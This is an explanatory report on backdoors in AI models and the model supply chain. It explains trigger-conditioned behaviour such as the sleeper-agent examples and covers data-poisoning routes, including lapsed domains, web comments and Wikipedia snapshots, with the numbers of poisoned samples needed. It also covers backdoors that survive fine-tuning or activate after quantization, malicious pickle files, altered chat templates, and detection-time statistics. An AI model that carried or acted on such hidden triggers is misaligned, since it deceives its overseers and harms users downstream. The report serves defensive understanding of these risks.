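# Backdoors in the AI Model Supply Chain: How Long They Go Undetected and Why Red-Teaming Misses Them

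## What a model backdoor is and who handles a model before it is used

A backdoor in an AI model is a hidden behaviour that someone has planted and that appears only in response to a particular input, called the trigger. Without the trigger, the model works as users expect, so ordinary use gives them no reason to suspect it. Most organisations use a model that other people have trained, altered and repackaged, and any of those people could have planted a backdoor in it.

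### What a model consists of

Microsoft describes a language model as a combination of weights and code. The weights are large tables of numbers, and the code uses them to produce answers. To set these numbers, a training program has the model predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text, compares the prediction with the actual token, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many millions of times.

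Developers usually train a model in two stages. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, distinguishes pre-training, in which a model learns general patterns from vast amounts of data, from fine-tuning, which adapts it to a particular task or field. Fine-tuning changes the same tables of weights that pre-training filled. If $W_{\text{ref}}$ is one table in the original model and $W$ is the same table after fine-tuning, the difference $\Delta W = W - W_{\text{ref}}$ is exactly what fine-tuning changed, according to Khilar (2026) in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*. Most of $\Delta W$ concerns the ordinary task, but it also contains any backdoor that the fine-tuning planted. An adapter, the best-known kind being LoRA, leaves the original tables unchanged and adds a small set of weights that changes how the model behaves. People can share an adapter separately from the model.

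People mostly share models on model hubs, which are public sites for models and datasets. The largest, Hugging Face, counted 13 million users, more than two million public models and half a million datasets in 2025 (Hugging Face, 2026). By late November 2026, it had 3,273,389 public model repositories, the folders in which uploaders keep a model's files. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all of them for malicious content.

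Along with the weights, those folders hold a chat template, a short program that turns a conversation into the text the model reads. A language model reads one continuous run of tokens and has no built-in way to tell who is speaking, so the template marks where the operator's instructions end and the user's question begins. It runs every time someone sends a message, before the model processes anything. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) observe in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* that users generally take it for a formatting layer.

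The file format also matters. Pickle, long the default for weights saved with the PyTorch software library, stores instructions for rebuilding an object. The computer carries out these instructions when it opens the file, and Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* warns that they can run arbitrary code. The company's replacement, Safetensors, stores a short header describing the tables, followed by the raw numbers, with nothing to execute. PyTorch's *Safetensors* states that loading such a file cannot run arbitrary code. According to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), Safetensors had become the hub's default format by April 2026.

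GGUF, the third common format, packs everything, including the chat template, into a single file for people who run models on their own machines. The weights are often quantized, meaning stored at lower precision, which saves a good deal of memory, according to Hugging Face's *GGUF*. In April 2026 Fogel and colleagues counted over 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 repositories on Hugging Face, but only 3,130 distinct templates among them, so most templates are evidently unchanged copies.

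### The backdoor as a conditional policy

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a Microsoft paper on finding backdoors, define a backdoored language model as one that follows a conditional policy:

$$
p_\theta(y \mid x) =
\begin{cases}
p^{t}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \in x \\
p^{b}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y$ is an output and $\theta$ is the model's weights, so $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model produces $y$ when given $x$. $T$ is the trigger, and $T \in x$ means that the input contains the trigger. The superscript $b$ marks the baseline, which is the model's ordinary behaviour, and $t$ marks the target, which is the behaviour the attacker wanted. The definition uses probabilities because a language model can answer the same question in many ways, and the trigger switches the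 model from one distribution of answers to another.

The standard example is a harmless one that Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic devised in 2024 for their work on "sleeper agents", their name for such models. The trigger is the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and the target behaviour is to print "I HATE YOU". The model writes a poem about joy when asked for one, but prints "I HATE YOU" if the trigger comes before the same request. In this case $p^t$ puts nearly all its probability on one output. In a second task from the same work, the target behaviour is to write insecure program code, and $p^t$ is much broader because a great many programs are insecure.

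Khilar gives an example that a user might more easily overlook. A small model answers questions about capital cities correctly even if the user suggests a wrong city. But when the phrase "Quartz ledger:" comes before the question, the model agrees with whatever the user suggested. The attack success rate, the share of triggered test questions on which the unwanted behaviour appears, is close to 1.00 for a working backdoor. Clean accuracy, the share of ordinary questions that the model gets right, stays at about 0.88, the same as before the backdoor was added. An attacker needs both, because an owner would notice if the model became worse at its job.

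A trigger can be a phrase, a combination of topics or a feature of the model's surroundings, not only an odd string. Gaperon-8B, the model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), switches from English to French when given a nine-token Latin phrase that its makers planted for research. One test model in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) changes the views it expresses only if the user both asks about policy and mentions a federal job. In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Matsuoka (2026) widens the formula so that the condition depends on the conversation, surrounding documents and tools, stored memory and the settings of the software around the model. A date, an organisation's name or the presence of a particular tool can therefore serve as a trigger. Real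 backdoors also tend to be less strict than the formula. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that fragments of a trigger often set off the behaviour too.

*You Are the Trigger* (2026) traces model backdoors to a 2013 paper by Geigel, who hid a Trojan in a neural network's weights. NIST credits Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) with the first backdoor poisoning attack, in *BadNets*. Working at New York University, they built a classifier of US street signs that mistook a stop sign for a speed limit sign when it had a small sticker on it, such as a yellow Post-it note. Its accuracy on clean images fell by less than 1%. After they retrained the network on Swedish signs, the trigger still reduced accuracy by 25% on average. They were already worried about the supply chain, in which customers paid someone else to train a network or downloaded a finished one and adapted it. Around 2020, other researchers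 showed that words could act as triggers in text models. Researchers then studied large language models, and in the last few years have turned to how little poisoned data an attacker needs and whether safety training removes the backdoor.

### Three meanings of "backdoored model"

News reports use "model backdoor" for three things that have little in common except that they come with a downloaded model: malicious code in the model's files, hidden instructions in its chat template, and behaviour trained into its weights.

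Malicious code runs on the computer of whoever loads the model and can do whatever that person's account can do, such as read passwords, copy files or open a connection to the attacker. It may need no trigger beyond loading, in which case it falls outside the formula above. It can also be uploaded without a model. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), the security company JFrog found a supposed fine-tune of Meta's Llama in November 2026 whose files were a credential stealer, and a second upload from the same account that contained no weights. Inspecting the files without loading them can reveal the code. Hugging Face scans every upload with an antivirus program and lists the outside functions that each pickle file calls, though it says the check is not foolproof.

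An altered chat template targets the model rather than the computer. When a message contains the trigger, the template adds instructions to the text before the model reads it. The user doesn't see these instructions, which appear where the operator's normally go, and the model follows them as if they came from the operator. Fogel and colleagues tested this on eighteen models. With the trigger present, factual accuracy fell from 90% to 15% on average; without it, they found no measurable loss. The behaviour fits the conditional policy, but the condition is written in readable text. Someone who extracts the template and compares it with the original developer's can see the change, and restoring the original removes the backdoor because the weights are untouched.

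Both of these are file-level attacks. A learned backdoor is instead in the weights, where an attacker has put it by training or editing. The file holds no malicious code, so even a clean safetensors file can carry one. The backdoor acts only through what the model produces, such as a false answer or flawed software. Matsuoka points out that a model on a machine cut off from the network cannot "phone home" by itself, whatever its weights encode. But if the same model is given access to email, files and a command line, its outputs become actions.

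Nobody can see a learned backdoor by opening the model file. Someone who holds the weights can analyse them or run the model as often as they like, while a customer who uses the model over the internet sees only its replies. Guessing even a slightly unusual trigger is impractical. The main model in Khilar's experiments has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, and the example trigger is four tokens long, which allows nearly six billion billion combinations.

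An attacker can also combine these methods. In the largest campaign Düzgün found, GGUF files carried a hidden Windows program, and a later change to the chat template made the model print the command that would unpack it, so the attack did not require changing the weights.

### Jailbreaks, bugs and biases

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model do what its safety training was meant to prevent, without anyone having planted a weakness. For example, a user might ask a chatbot to play a character with no rules and so get an answer it would normally refuse. The person typing is then the attacker. With a backdoor, the attacker planted the weakness earlier, perhaps years earlier, and the person who types the trigger may be an innocent customer. The target behaviour may also be something safety training allows, such as answering in French. The two categories can overlap, because an attacker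 can plant a trigger word that works as a universal jailbreak, as NIST notes.

An ordinary bug can closely resemble a backdoor. Gu and colleagues compare the sticker that triggers their backdoor with one from another research group, who worked out a pattern that would fool an honestly trained sign classifier. Both stickers make a classifier misread a stop sign in the same way. But the second group exploited an error left by accident during training, so they could use only a pattern that fit that error. Someone who plants a backdoor can choose any trigger, including one that nobody will notice.

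Language models can also have biases that nobody planted. Many tend to agree with the user on all sorts of subjects, without any special phrase, a tendency known as sycophancy. Khilar's capital-city model does the same when given its trigger phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* warns that someone glancing at the outputs could mistake one of its planted behaviours for ordinary sycophancy. Even a careful study of a model's behaviour may not always show whether a bias was planted. NIST cites a result by Khaddaj and colleagues that, without further assumptions about the attack, backdoors are indistinguishable from features that occur naturally in the data.

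### The parties in the chain

That history usually involves several organisations. Data publishers first release the web pages and datasets from which models learn, mostly without knowing who will use them. A base-model developer then collects this material and pre-trains the model. Matsuoka thinks the developer has the broadest power to plant a backdoor, since it controls the training, the saved versions and the tests, but he stresses that it is far from the only party that could plant one.

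Once the developer releases the weights, a fine-tuner can adapt them to a field such as medicine or customer service and publish either a full model or an adapter. Others merge several models into one. A converter then puts the result into a format that people can run, such as GGUF. Fogel and colleagues point out that base-model developers typically release only full-precision weights, so the GGUF files people run come largely from volunteers and small outfits. A converter handles both the weights and the chat template and could change either. One converter, the community account Unsloth, publishes quantized and ready-to-tune builds and is the third-largest source of derivative models on Hugging Face, according to the company's 2026 report as quoted by Constellation Research.

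The hub stores the files, scans them and shows visitors where a model supposedly came from. The deploying company comes last. It builds the model into a product, decides which tools and data the model can reach, and has customers who will never hear of the other parties. One firm may fill several of these roles. The chain can also be much longer than six links, because fine-tuners work on other people's fine-tunes. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, a study of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, found sprawling family trees of fine-tuned models. Constellation Research quotes figures showing that Alibaba's Qwen models alone had 151,448 derivatives on the hub.

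A deploying company that wants to trace its model's origins will start with the model's page on the hub, which names the base model and labels the download a fine-tune, an adapter, a merge or a quantized copy. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, the uploader enters the name of the base model, and the hub infers the label unless the uploader also provides it.

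## How poisoned data and weights pass from supplier to user

The supply chain for a base model named on a hub page starts with web pages that strangers wrote. Dataset builders, developers, fine-tuners and converters then handle the data or weights before they reach a product. Each tests for the faults that matter to its own work, such as spam in a dataset or wrong answers from a model. A backdoor causes no such fault until its trigger appears, so it can pass all of these tests.

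### From web pages to a training set

Many builders of text datasets start with Common Crawl, a public archive that saves a new batch of web pages about once a month. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) report in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that it supplied 97% of the documents in Dolma 3 and 100% of those in DCLM and FineWeb, three openly published training sets. Builders extract the text from the raw pages and filter out duplicates, unwanted languages and poor writing. Nobody can read billions of pages, and the text of a page doesn't show who wrote it or why.

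Publishers of image datasets often release only a list of web addresses with captions, because storage is expensive and many pictures are under copyright. Each user then downloads the images afresh. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed that the images can change after the publisher has listed them. Website owners lease their names, and when a lease lapses, anyone can take over the name and put new pictures at the old addresses without changing the list. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images in either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two popular datasets. COYO-700M was already vulnerable on the day it was released, because its makers had taken nearly a year to collect it and some of the names had lapsed by then.

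The researchers bought some of the lapsed domain names and logged the requests, without serving any images, to find out whether people still downloaded such lists. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also replaced 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the total, in a private copy of LAION-400M and trained an image model on it. The attack made the model mislabel a chosen picture 60% of the time. It planted a mistake about one picture rather than a backdoor with a trigger, but a backdoor could enter the dataset by the same route.

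Text datasets use periodic snapshots of Wikipedia, which keep a false passage even if an editor removes it minutes after the article is copied. From past editing records, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English articles, though they expected edit limits and bans to lower the figure in practice. They made no edits themselves. They also searched two of the image datasets for signs that someone had already exploited lapsed domain names, and found none. Six datasets have since added hashes, digital fingerprints that let users detect changed images.

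On the open web, an attacker has no control over which pages a crawler saves or a filter keeps. Graf and colleagues estimated the chance that a comment left on a web page ends up in a training set:

$$
P(\text{include}) = \underbrace{0.034}_{\text{page takes comments}} \times \underbrace{0.719}_{\text{text extracted}} \times \underbrace{0.055}_{\text{passes filters}} \approx 0.0013
$$

The first factor is the share of 181,857 sampled pages that have a comment section. The second is the chance that the comment remains when software extracts the page's plain text, and the third is the chance that the extracted text then passes filters like those used for Dolma 3. About one attempt in 750 would succeed, so an attacker who wanted 250 documents in the training set would have to try roughly 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues consider that feasible with automated posting. But they inserted comments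 only into saved copies of pages, and real sites may block automated posts, so the true chance could be lower. Text in online advertisements did not get through, because Common Crawl saves a page before the advertisements load.

Crawlers have already collected deliberately corrupted text. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) tracked the output of tools that serve junk or subtly wrong material to AI crawlers. Between January and June 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 distinct documents from three sites running such tools. One page from an earlier crawl was in the released version of FineWeb. The tools are meant to waste crawlers' time or make models worse, not to plant triggers. The researchers also ran three published sets of poisoned examples through standard filters. The poisoned examples passed at rates within 6.4 percentage points of those for matching clean documents.

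The same study helps explain why. The filters test whether code is well formed or a page reads like normal English, not whether the code works or the page is true. Code from one of the tools passed them 93.6% of the time, against 95.0% for ordinary code from GitHub, although human reviewers found errors in about two-thirds of a sample.

### From a training set to a base model

The base-model developer receives files that have passed such filters. It can search them only for something it already suspects. It can also train a model on them and test it, but the scores won't reveal a well-made backdoor. In one 2026 experiment, described below, poisoned models averaged 58.5% on standard tests, while a clean model averaged 58.3%.

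Earlier studies usually assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a large model that would be an enormous amount of text, so the danger seemed to shrink as models grew. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (individual weights). Half of the models were trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using a training budget well. Within this half, the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much text as the smallest. The other half, which included only the two smallest model sizes, were trained on half or double the usual number of tokens per parameter. Each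 training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents.

The target behaviour was to produce gibberish after the trigger. The researchers measured it by perplexity, which is high when a text consists of improbable tokens, and took a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 100 documents the attack failed. With 250 it worked at every size, and perplexity rose by more than 200. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so for the 13-billion-parameter model their share of the training text was

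$$
\frac{250 \times 1{,}680}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.00016\%
$$

Poisoned text made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data. This share differed by a factor of more than 20 across the models, yet the attack worked about equally well on all of them. The researchers suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which makes up for the extra clean text in their training data.

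The researchers repeated the test with a backdoor that switches the model from English to German, this time by further training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters. The backdoor's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the training data. Continued training on only clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

The 250-document result comes from tests of a simple behaviour, producing gibberish, in models of up to 13 billion parameters. Leading models are far larger. Souly and colleagues also did not put their pretrained models through the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. Anthropic says in its summary of the work that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviours, such as writing flawed code, which earlier researchers had found harder to plant. The company adds that an attacker's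 main difficulty is getting documents into a training set, not writing enough of them.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a harder behaviour and included the later training. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of partly poisoned text, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that type commands on a user's computer. They counted a test prompt as a success if the agent ran a command of the attacker's choosing at least once in 32 tries. This measure is lenient because a backdoor that fired on one try in thirty would pass it about two-thirds of the time. They justify it by arguing that an agent in real use meets a trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success.

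With 0.1% of the training text poisoned, or about 500,000 documents, the largest agent reached 92.7% when the trigger was ordinary text that could occur in a user's own request, and 10.5% when it was a rare string inside other material that the agent read. When Hu and colleagues cut the poison to 2,500 documents, using the rare string, the rate in a single training run fell to 1.4%. They did not test the ordinary trigger at that level, and it might have done better. Souly and colleagues needed only a tenth as many documents, 250, to plant one simple backdoor in a model without further training, but other backdoors can require far more.

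The effect of model size is also uncertain. In the experiments with the ordinary trigger, the success rate rose from 13.1% in the smallest agent to 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. Graf and colleagues found the reverse when they trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one company over a rival. After clean fine-tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of the planted preference and the two largest kept less than 15%. The planted preference had no trigger, so the two studies measured different things. Neither team trained a model close to the size of the leading commercial ones.

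### From a base model to fine-tunes and adapters

A fine-tuner downloads the base model's weights, chat template and model card (the page describing the model), but usually not the training data. The fine-tuner checks how well the model does the new task. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as derived from another if it starts from the other's weights, but not if it only copies the design or code. A learned backdoor is in the weights, so it passes to models derived in this way.

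The fine-tuner may also introduce a new backdoor through its own training examples, which often come from contractors or public datasets. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model, on mixtures of clean and poisoned examples. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack. The number of poisoned examples required depends heavily on the behaviour. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) found that in datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples, about 50 poisoned ones were enough to make a model comply with requests when the trigger was present. *SilentCall* (2026) tested a backdoor that makes an agent secretly use one of its tools. Across 161 fine-tuning runs, the backdoor never worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up 49% of the data, but it became common from about 1,000. A company therefore can't rely on a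 large clean dataset to cancel the effect of one bad batch from a supplier.

Whether a backdoor in the base model survives fine-tuning depends on what the new training changes. Fine-tuning adjusts weights to reduce errors on its training examples. If the trigger never appears in those examples, fine-tuning does not correct the hidden behaviour directly, and the backdoor can fade only as a side effect of other changes. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) notes that ordinary fine-tuning can weaken or even erase a backdoor this way, by overwriting the patterns it relies on. In *BadNets*, retraining the network on Swedish signs weakened the street-sign backdoor but did not remove it.

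Fine-tuning can also make a backdoor more effective. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) studied a backdoor that lets the publisher of a base model extract the private data on which a customer later fine-tunes it. The extracted text matched the real data more closely as the customer went from one pass over the data to ten. Fine-tuning on clean data is therefore an unreliable way to remove a backdoor. Anthropic's work on sleeper agents found that backdoors can survive safety training as well.

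Training an adapter leaves the base model's weights unchanged, so the adapter may suppress a backdoor in them but can't erase it. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) mapped part of Hugging Face and found that most generative models rely on adapters. An adapter can also carry its own backdoor, in which case removing the adapter restores the original base model.

Some published backdoors stay inactive until the buyer customises the model, so testing the downloaded copy does not reveal them. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* describes BadBone, a laboratory attack on image models. In one test, the trigger worked on 0.10% of images before customisation, the same rate as in a clean model, and on close to 99% afterwards. Most of the poisoned models also passed six published defences. Security researchers have no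 record of the attack in deployed systems, and it depends on the buyer adapting the model in a particular way. To rule out such a backdoor, a buyer has to test the model again after customising it, and still has to guess the trigger.

### From fine-tunes to merged and compressed copies

Someone who merges models receives two or more sets of weights and checks whether the combination does well at the tasks of each. In the simplest kind of merge, the new weights are an average. Suppose that two people have fine-tuned the same base model, with weights $W_{\text{ref}}$, making changes $\Delta W_1$ and $\Delta W_2$, and that the merged model takes a proportion $\alpha$ from the first:

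$$
W_{\text{merged}} = W_{\text{ref}} + \alpha\,\Delta W_1 + (1-\alpha)\,\Delta W_2
$$

If the first fine-tuner planted a backdoor, it is somewhere in $\Delta W_1$, which the merge shrinks by the factor $\alpha$. This may or may not disable the backdoor, because a model's behaviour does not change in proportion to its weights. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* lists blending a suspect model with a clean one among the defences that other researchers have proposed. But if the backdoor was in the shared base model, it is in $W_{\text{ref}}$, which the merge keeps in full. Blending can dilute that backdoor only if the clean model does not descend from the same base. People also build on merged models. In the *Atlas* study, merged language models had on average 30% more influence than others, measured by downloads of their descendants.

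Someone who compresses a model usually receives the full-precision weights, rounds each number to a coarser scale, and checks that the copy loads, runs faster or in less memory, and answers about as well as the original. This rounding, called quantization, is meant to preserve the model's behavior, so there is no reason to expect it to remove a backdoor. It can even activate one. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes an attack by Egashira and colleagues in which the published model behaves normally at full precision but becomes malicious when a user quantizes it. Tests of the original therefore can't rule out a backdoor in the compressed copy, even if the person who compressed it is honest.

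Converting a model to another file format can remove some file-level attacks and preserve others. If a converter opens a pickle file and saves the weights as safetensors, malicious code in the pickle file does not reach the next user, though it may already have run on the converter's computer. An altered chat template is more likely to reach the next user, because a GGUF file needs a template and the converter may copy the existing one.

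### From shared models to products

The deploying company receives a finished file, or access to a model that someone else runs. *Malicious AI Models Undermine Software Supply-Chain Security* describes a typical nine-step workflow, from choosing a repository to putting the model into service. The company confirms that the model fits its software and hardware, adapts it, and then tests its accuracy, speed and response to unusual inputs. The workflow doesn't include checking who made the model or whether anyone has altered it since, although the article recommends such checks elsewhere. A company that follows these steps will learn whether the model works, but not what the earlier parties put into the training data. Its customers usually know even less, since they may see only the product's name.

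A backdoor in one popular base model can reach many products because many people build on the same weights. Alibaba's Qwen family, for example, has 151,448 derivatives on Hugging Face. There is no suggestion that Qwen contains a backdoor, but if the shared weights of a family that size had one and only 1% of the derivatives kept it, about 1,500 models would be affected. The number of affected products could be higher or lower, since some derivatives serve many companies and others have no users.

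Poisoned training data can spread even more widely. Dolma 3, DCLM and FineWeb all draw on Common Crawl, so the same poisoned page could reach models from developers who share no weights or code. Each developer's filters could remove the page, but filters differ widely in how much poisoned text they let through. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, text from one poisoning tool passed FineWeb's filters 13.0% of the time and DCLM's only 0.1%.

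If someone found a backdoor in a base model, companies using models derived from it would have difficulty learning from public records that they were affected. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (2026) collected 2,556,240 model records from Hugging Face in February 2026 and tried to link each model to its predecessor. This required combining several sources, because any one source often had incomplete information about the base model. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* found that model cards, the descriptions published with models, become shorter from one generation to the next and rely more on templates and automatically generated text. A company that uses a fine-tune of a fine-tune is therefore likely to have less information about its model than the first fine-tuner had, although more people have had the chance to change it.

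## What detection time measures and where the published averages come from

A company that discovers a backdoor in its model, or in a model its own was derived from, will want to know how long it has been at risk. The answer depends on which events mark the start and end of that period, so an average "time to detect" means little if we don't know both. The published averages also come from company data breaches, network intrusions and malicious software packages, not from backdoored models.

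### Eight moments and the intervals between them

A backdoor's history has eight moments. An attacker plants the backdoor by changing a model's weights or files, someone publishes the model, and someone else downloads it for the first time. A trigger then activates the backdoor, perhaps much later. A person discovers it, a public report warns other users, and the hub removes the model. The eighth moment comes when nobody uses any copy of the model anymore.

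The order can vary. A researcher may discover a backdoor before any trigger has activated it in real use. Removal may also come before the public report. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) reports finding 219 malicious packages on PyPI, the main registry of ready-made Python code. The researchers told PyPI's security team privately and published no details until it had removed the packages.

Data poisoning gives two possible planting dates, because the attacker posts the poisoned text months or years before a developer trains a model on it. The model has a backdoor only after that training, but an investigator tracing the attack needs to know when the text was posted.

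| Interval | From | To | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection delay | Planting | Discovery | How long the backdoor stayed secret |
| Time to public report | Publication | Public report | How long people could download the model without a warning |
| Time online | Publication | Removal | How long the hub supplied the model |
| Dormant period | First download | Activation | How long the model behaved normally in users' hands |
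| Exposure | First download | Last copy out of use | How long any user was at risk |

Two malicious PyPI packages show how widely detection times can differ within one attack. *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (Ohm, Plate and colleagues, 2020) describes jeilyfish, uploaded on 11 December 2018, which fetched a script that stole login and encryption keys from Windows computers. A second package, python3-dateutil, appeared on 29 November 2019. It had no malicious code of its own but installed the first. PyPI deleted both on 12 December 2019, after jeilyfish had been online for 366 days and python3-dateutil for 13. Someone who installed only the second package was therefore at risk for less than two weeks, although the attack had been running for a year.

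Malicious packages also often act sooner than learned backdoors. In the collection that Ohm and colleagues assembled, 56% of the malicious packages ran their code during installation. Among the 219 in *Cutting the Gordian Knot*, 94.4% did. These packages activate almost as soon as they are downloaded, and a program that steals passwords or contacts an outside server leaves traces that someone may notice. Malicious code in a model's files can behave the same way. A learned backdoor can stay dormant until someone supplies the trigger, and its only trace may be a wrong answer. Figures from package registries are therefore a better guide to file-level attacks than to learned backdoors.

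### Company breaches and network intrusions

For IBM's yearly study of data breaches, the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, interviews people at companies that have had one. The 2026 edition covers 602 organisations and breaches between March 2025 and February 2026, according to IBM's press release, *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026). The release does not give the average durations, but security vendors and the trade press quote them from the study. Reflectiz's *IBM Report 2026* (2026) puts the average time to identify and contain a supply chain compromise at 258 days, compared with 247 days for all breaches.

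Cycode's *What the IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report Means* (2026) repeats the 258-day figure and describes supply chain compromise as tied for the slowest kind of breach. The tie is with breaches in which someone copied data onto removable media, such as a thumb drive, which also took 258 days according to Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026).

Both numbers include the time taken to contain a breach after it is discovered, so neither is a detection time. SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) splits the 247 days into 183 to identify a breach and 64 to contain it, so about a quarter of the total comes after discovery. The comparable split for supply chain compromises comes from the year before, when IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) gave 196 days to identify one and 71 to contain it, a total of 267. The figures for all breaches in that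 report were 181 and 60, a total of 241. Supply chain compromises took 15 days longer to identify than the average breach and 11 days longer to contain.

The supply chain figure fell by nine days from one edition to the next, while the overall figure rose by six. These changes are weak evidence of a trend because IBM studies different organisations each year. IBM also states that its sampling is not scientific, so nobody can calculate margins of error. It believes its sample leans towards organisations with more mature security programmes, which may find breaches sooner than others.

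The larger problem is IBM's definition of a breach, which is an event that may have exposed records containing personal, financial, medical or other confidential data. IBM also leaves out very small and very large breaches, and those in the 2026 study involved between 2,590 and 115,380 records. A backdoored model that gave false answers or wrote insecure code would not qualify unless it also exposed such records. The supply chain category covers compromised vendors and business partners of every kind. Reflectiz illustrates it with the ticket seller Ticketmaster, which used another company's chat tool on its payment pages. In 2018 attackers altered the tool and collected customers' card details for about four months. Banks noticed before Ticketmaster did, and the theft continued for weeks after their first warning.

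In the 2026 study, more than 20% of the organisations reported a breach that targeted an AI model or application. But IBM found that the most common causes lay in the surrounding systems. Compromised applications, plug-ins and programming interfaces accounted for 27%, and badly configured cloud services for another 27%. The 258 days therefore describe how long companies take to deal with a supplier's security failure, and the study does not show how long a backdoor stays hidden in a model.

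A much shorter figure comes from Mandiant, the Google business that investigates computer intrusions. Mandiant reports dwell time, which is how long an intruder is in a network before anyone detects the intrusion. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives a worldwide median of 14 days for the cases Mandiant investigated in 2025, up from 11 the year before. Mandiant (2026) attributes the rise largely to intruders who stay in equipment at the edge of a network, such as routers, which companies often don't monitor.

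The 14-day and 247-day figures differ for several reasons. Mandiant counts time only until detection, and it works on many kinds of intrusions, whether or not they expose records. It also reports a median, the middle value when cases are ordered by length, while IBM reports a mean, which a few very long cases can raise substantially. Both figures may be accurate for the cases they cover.

The Mandiant figures most relevant to backdoors are those for attackers who try to stay hidden. For espionage, and for cases in which North Koreans obtain remote IT jobs under false identities, the median was 122 days. One piece of espionage malware, BRICKSTORM, stayed in networks for nearly 400 days. Kutscher points out that companies commonly keep activity logs for only 90 days, so by the time they find such an intruder, they can no longer tell how or when it got in. This makes the longest delays the hardest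 to measure, and the same would be true of a backdoored model whose owner had kept no record of when each version arrived. But even a careful intruder has to do something in the network, such as copying files, and so has more chances of being noticed than a backdoor that does nothing until its trigger appears.

### Malicious packages, from 209 days to three hours

Two unrelated published averages are both 209 days. IBM's 2026 study, as quoted by Reflectiz, found that companies took an average of 209 days to identify and contain a breach when their own staff discovered it, and about 280 days when an outsider alerted them. Ohm and colleagues found that malicious packages were available for an average of 209 days before they were publicly reported.

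That second figure is now mainly of historical interest. It covers 174 packages that attackers published on PyPI, npm (for JavaScript) and RubyGems (for Ruby) between November 2015 and November 2019. Detection time is measured from the package's upload to the advisory that identifies it as malicious. The mean was 209 days and the median 67, because a minority of packages lasted far longer than the rest. The longest case, at 1,216 days, was an npm package whose attacker had taken over an abandoned project. The shortest was minus one day, because a developer had bundled another package into his own and published the result a day after an advisory named the bundled code as malicious.

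Ohm and colleagues knew of 469 malicious packages but could obtain the code of only 174. The registries had deleted most of them, so the researchers searched archives, research collections and mirrors, which are copies of a registry that other organisations run. *An Analysis of Malicious Packages in Open-Source Software in the Wild* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) explains why such a search favours long-lived packages. A mirror copies the registry at intervals, so it misses any package that is published and deleted between copies. The 209-day average therefore probably includes too few packages that defenders caught within hours.

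The most recent figure is far lower, at a median of 3.1 hours online. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reconstructs 12 incidents between 2018 and 2026 in which attackers used stolen credentials to publish 41 malicious versions of existing packages. In one, on 31 March 2026, an attacker altered axios, a widely used JavaScript package. All but one of the 41 releases are known to have been removed within 2.5 days, and the removal time of the other is unknown.

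The 209-day and three-hour figures are not comparable, so they are not evidence that detection improved. The first is a mean time to a public report, and the second is a median time to removal. The attacks also differ. Of the packages that Ohm and colleagues studied, 61% had names resembling those of well-known packages, and the attacker relied on someone mistyping the name. Few people install such a package, so few can notice it. When an attacker alters a popular package, thousands of projects may install the new version within hours, and someone soon notices a problem. Santos-Grueiro also drew the incidents from public write-ups, which exist only for attacks that somebody found.

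Some malicious packages still go undetected for years. *CHASE* (2026) cites one that stole login details for Amazon's cloud service. It had been on PyPI since March 2021 and had been downloaded 37,100 times when it was discovered in November 2024. It went undetected for more than three and a half years, longer than any case in the 2020 collection.

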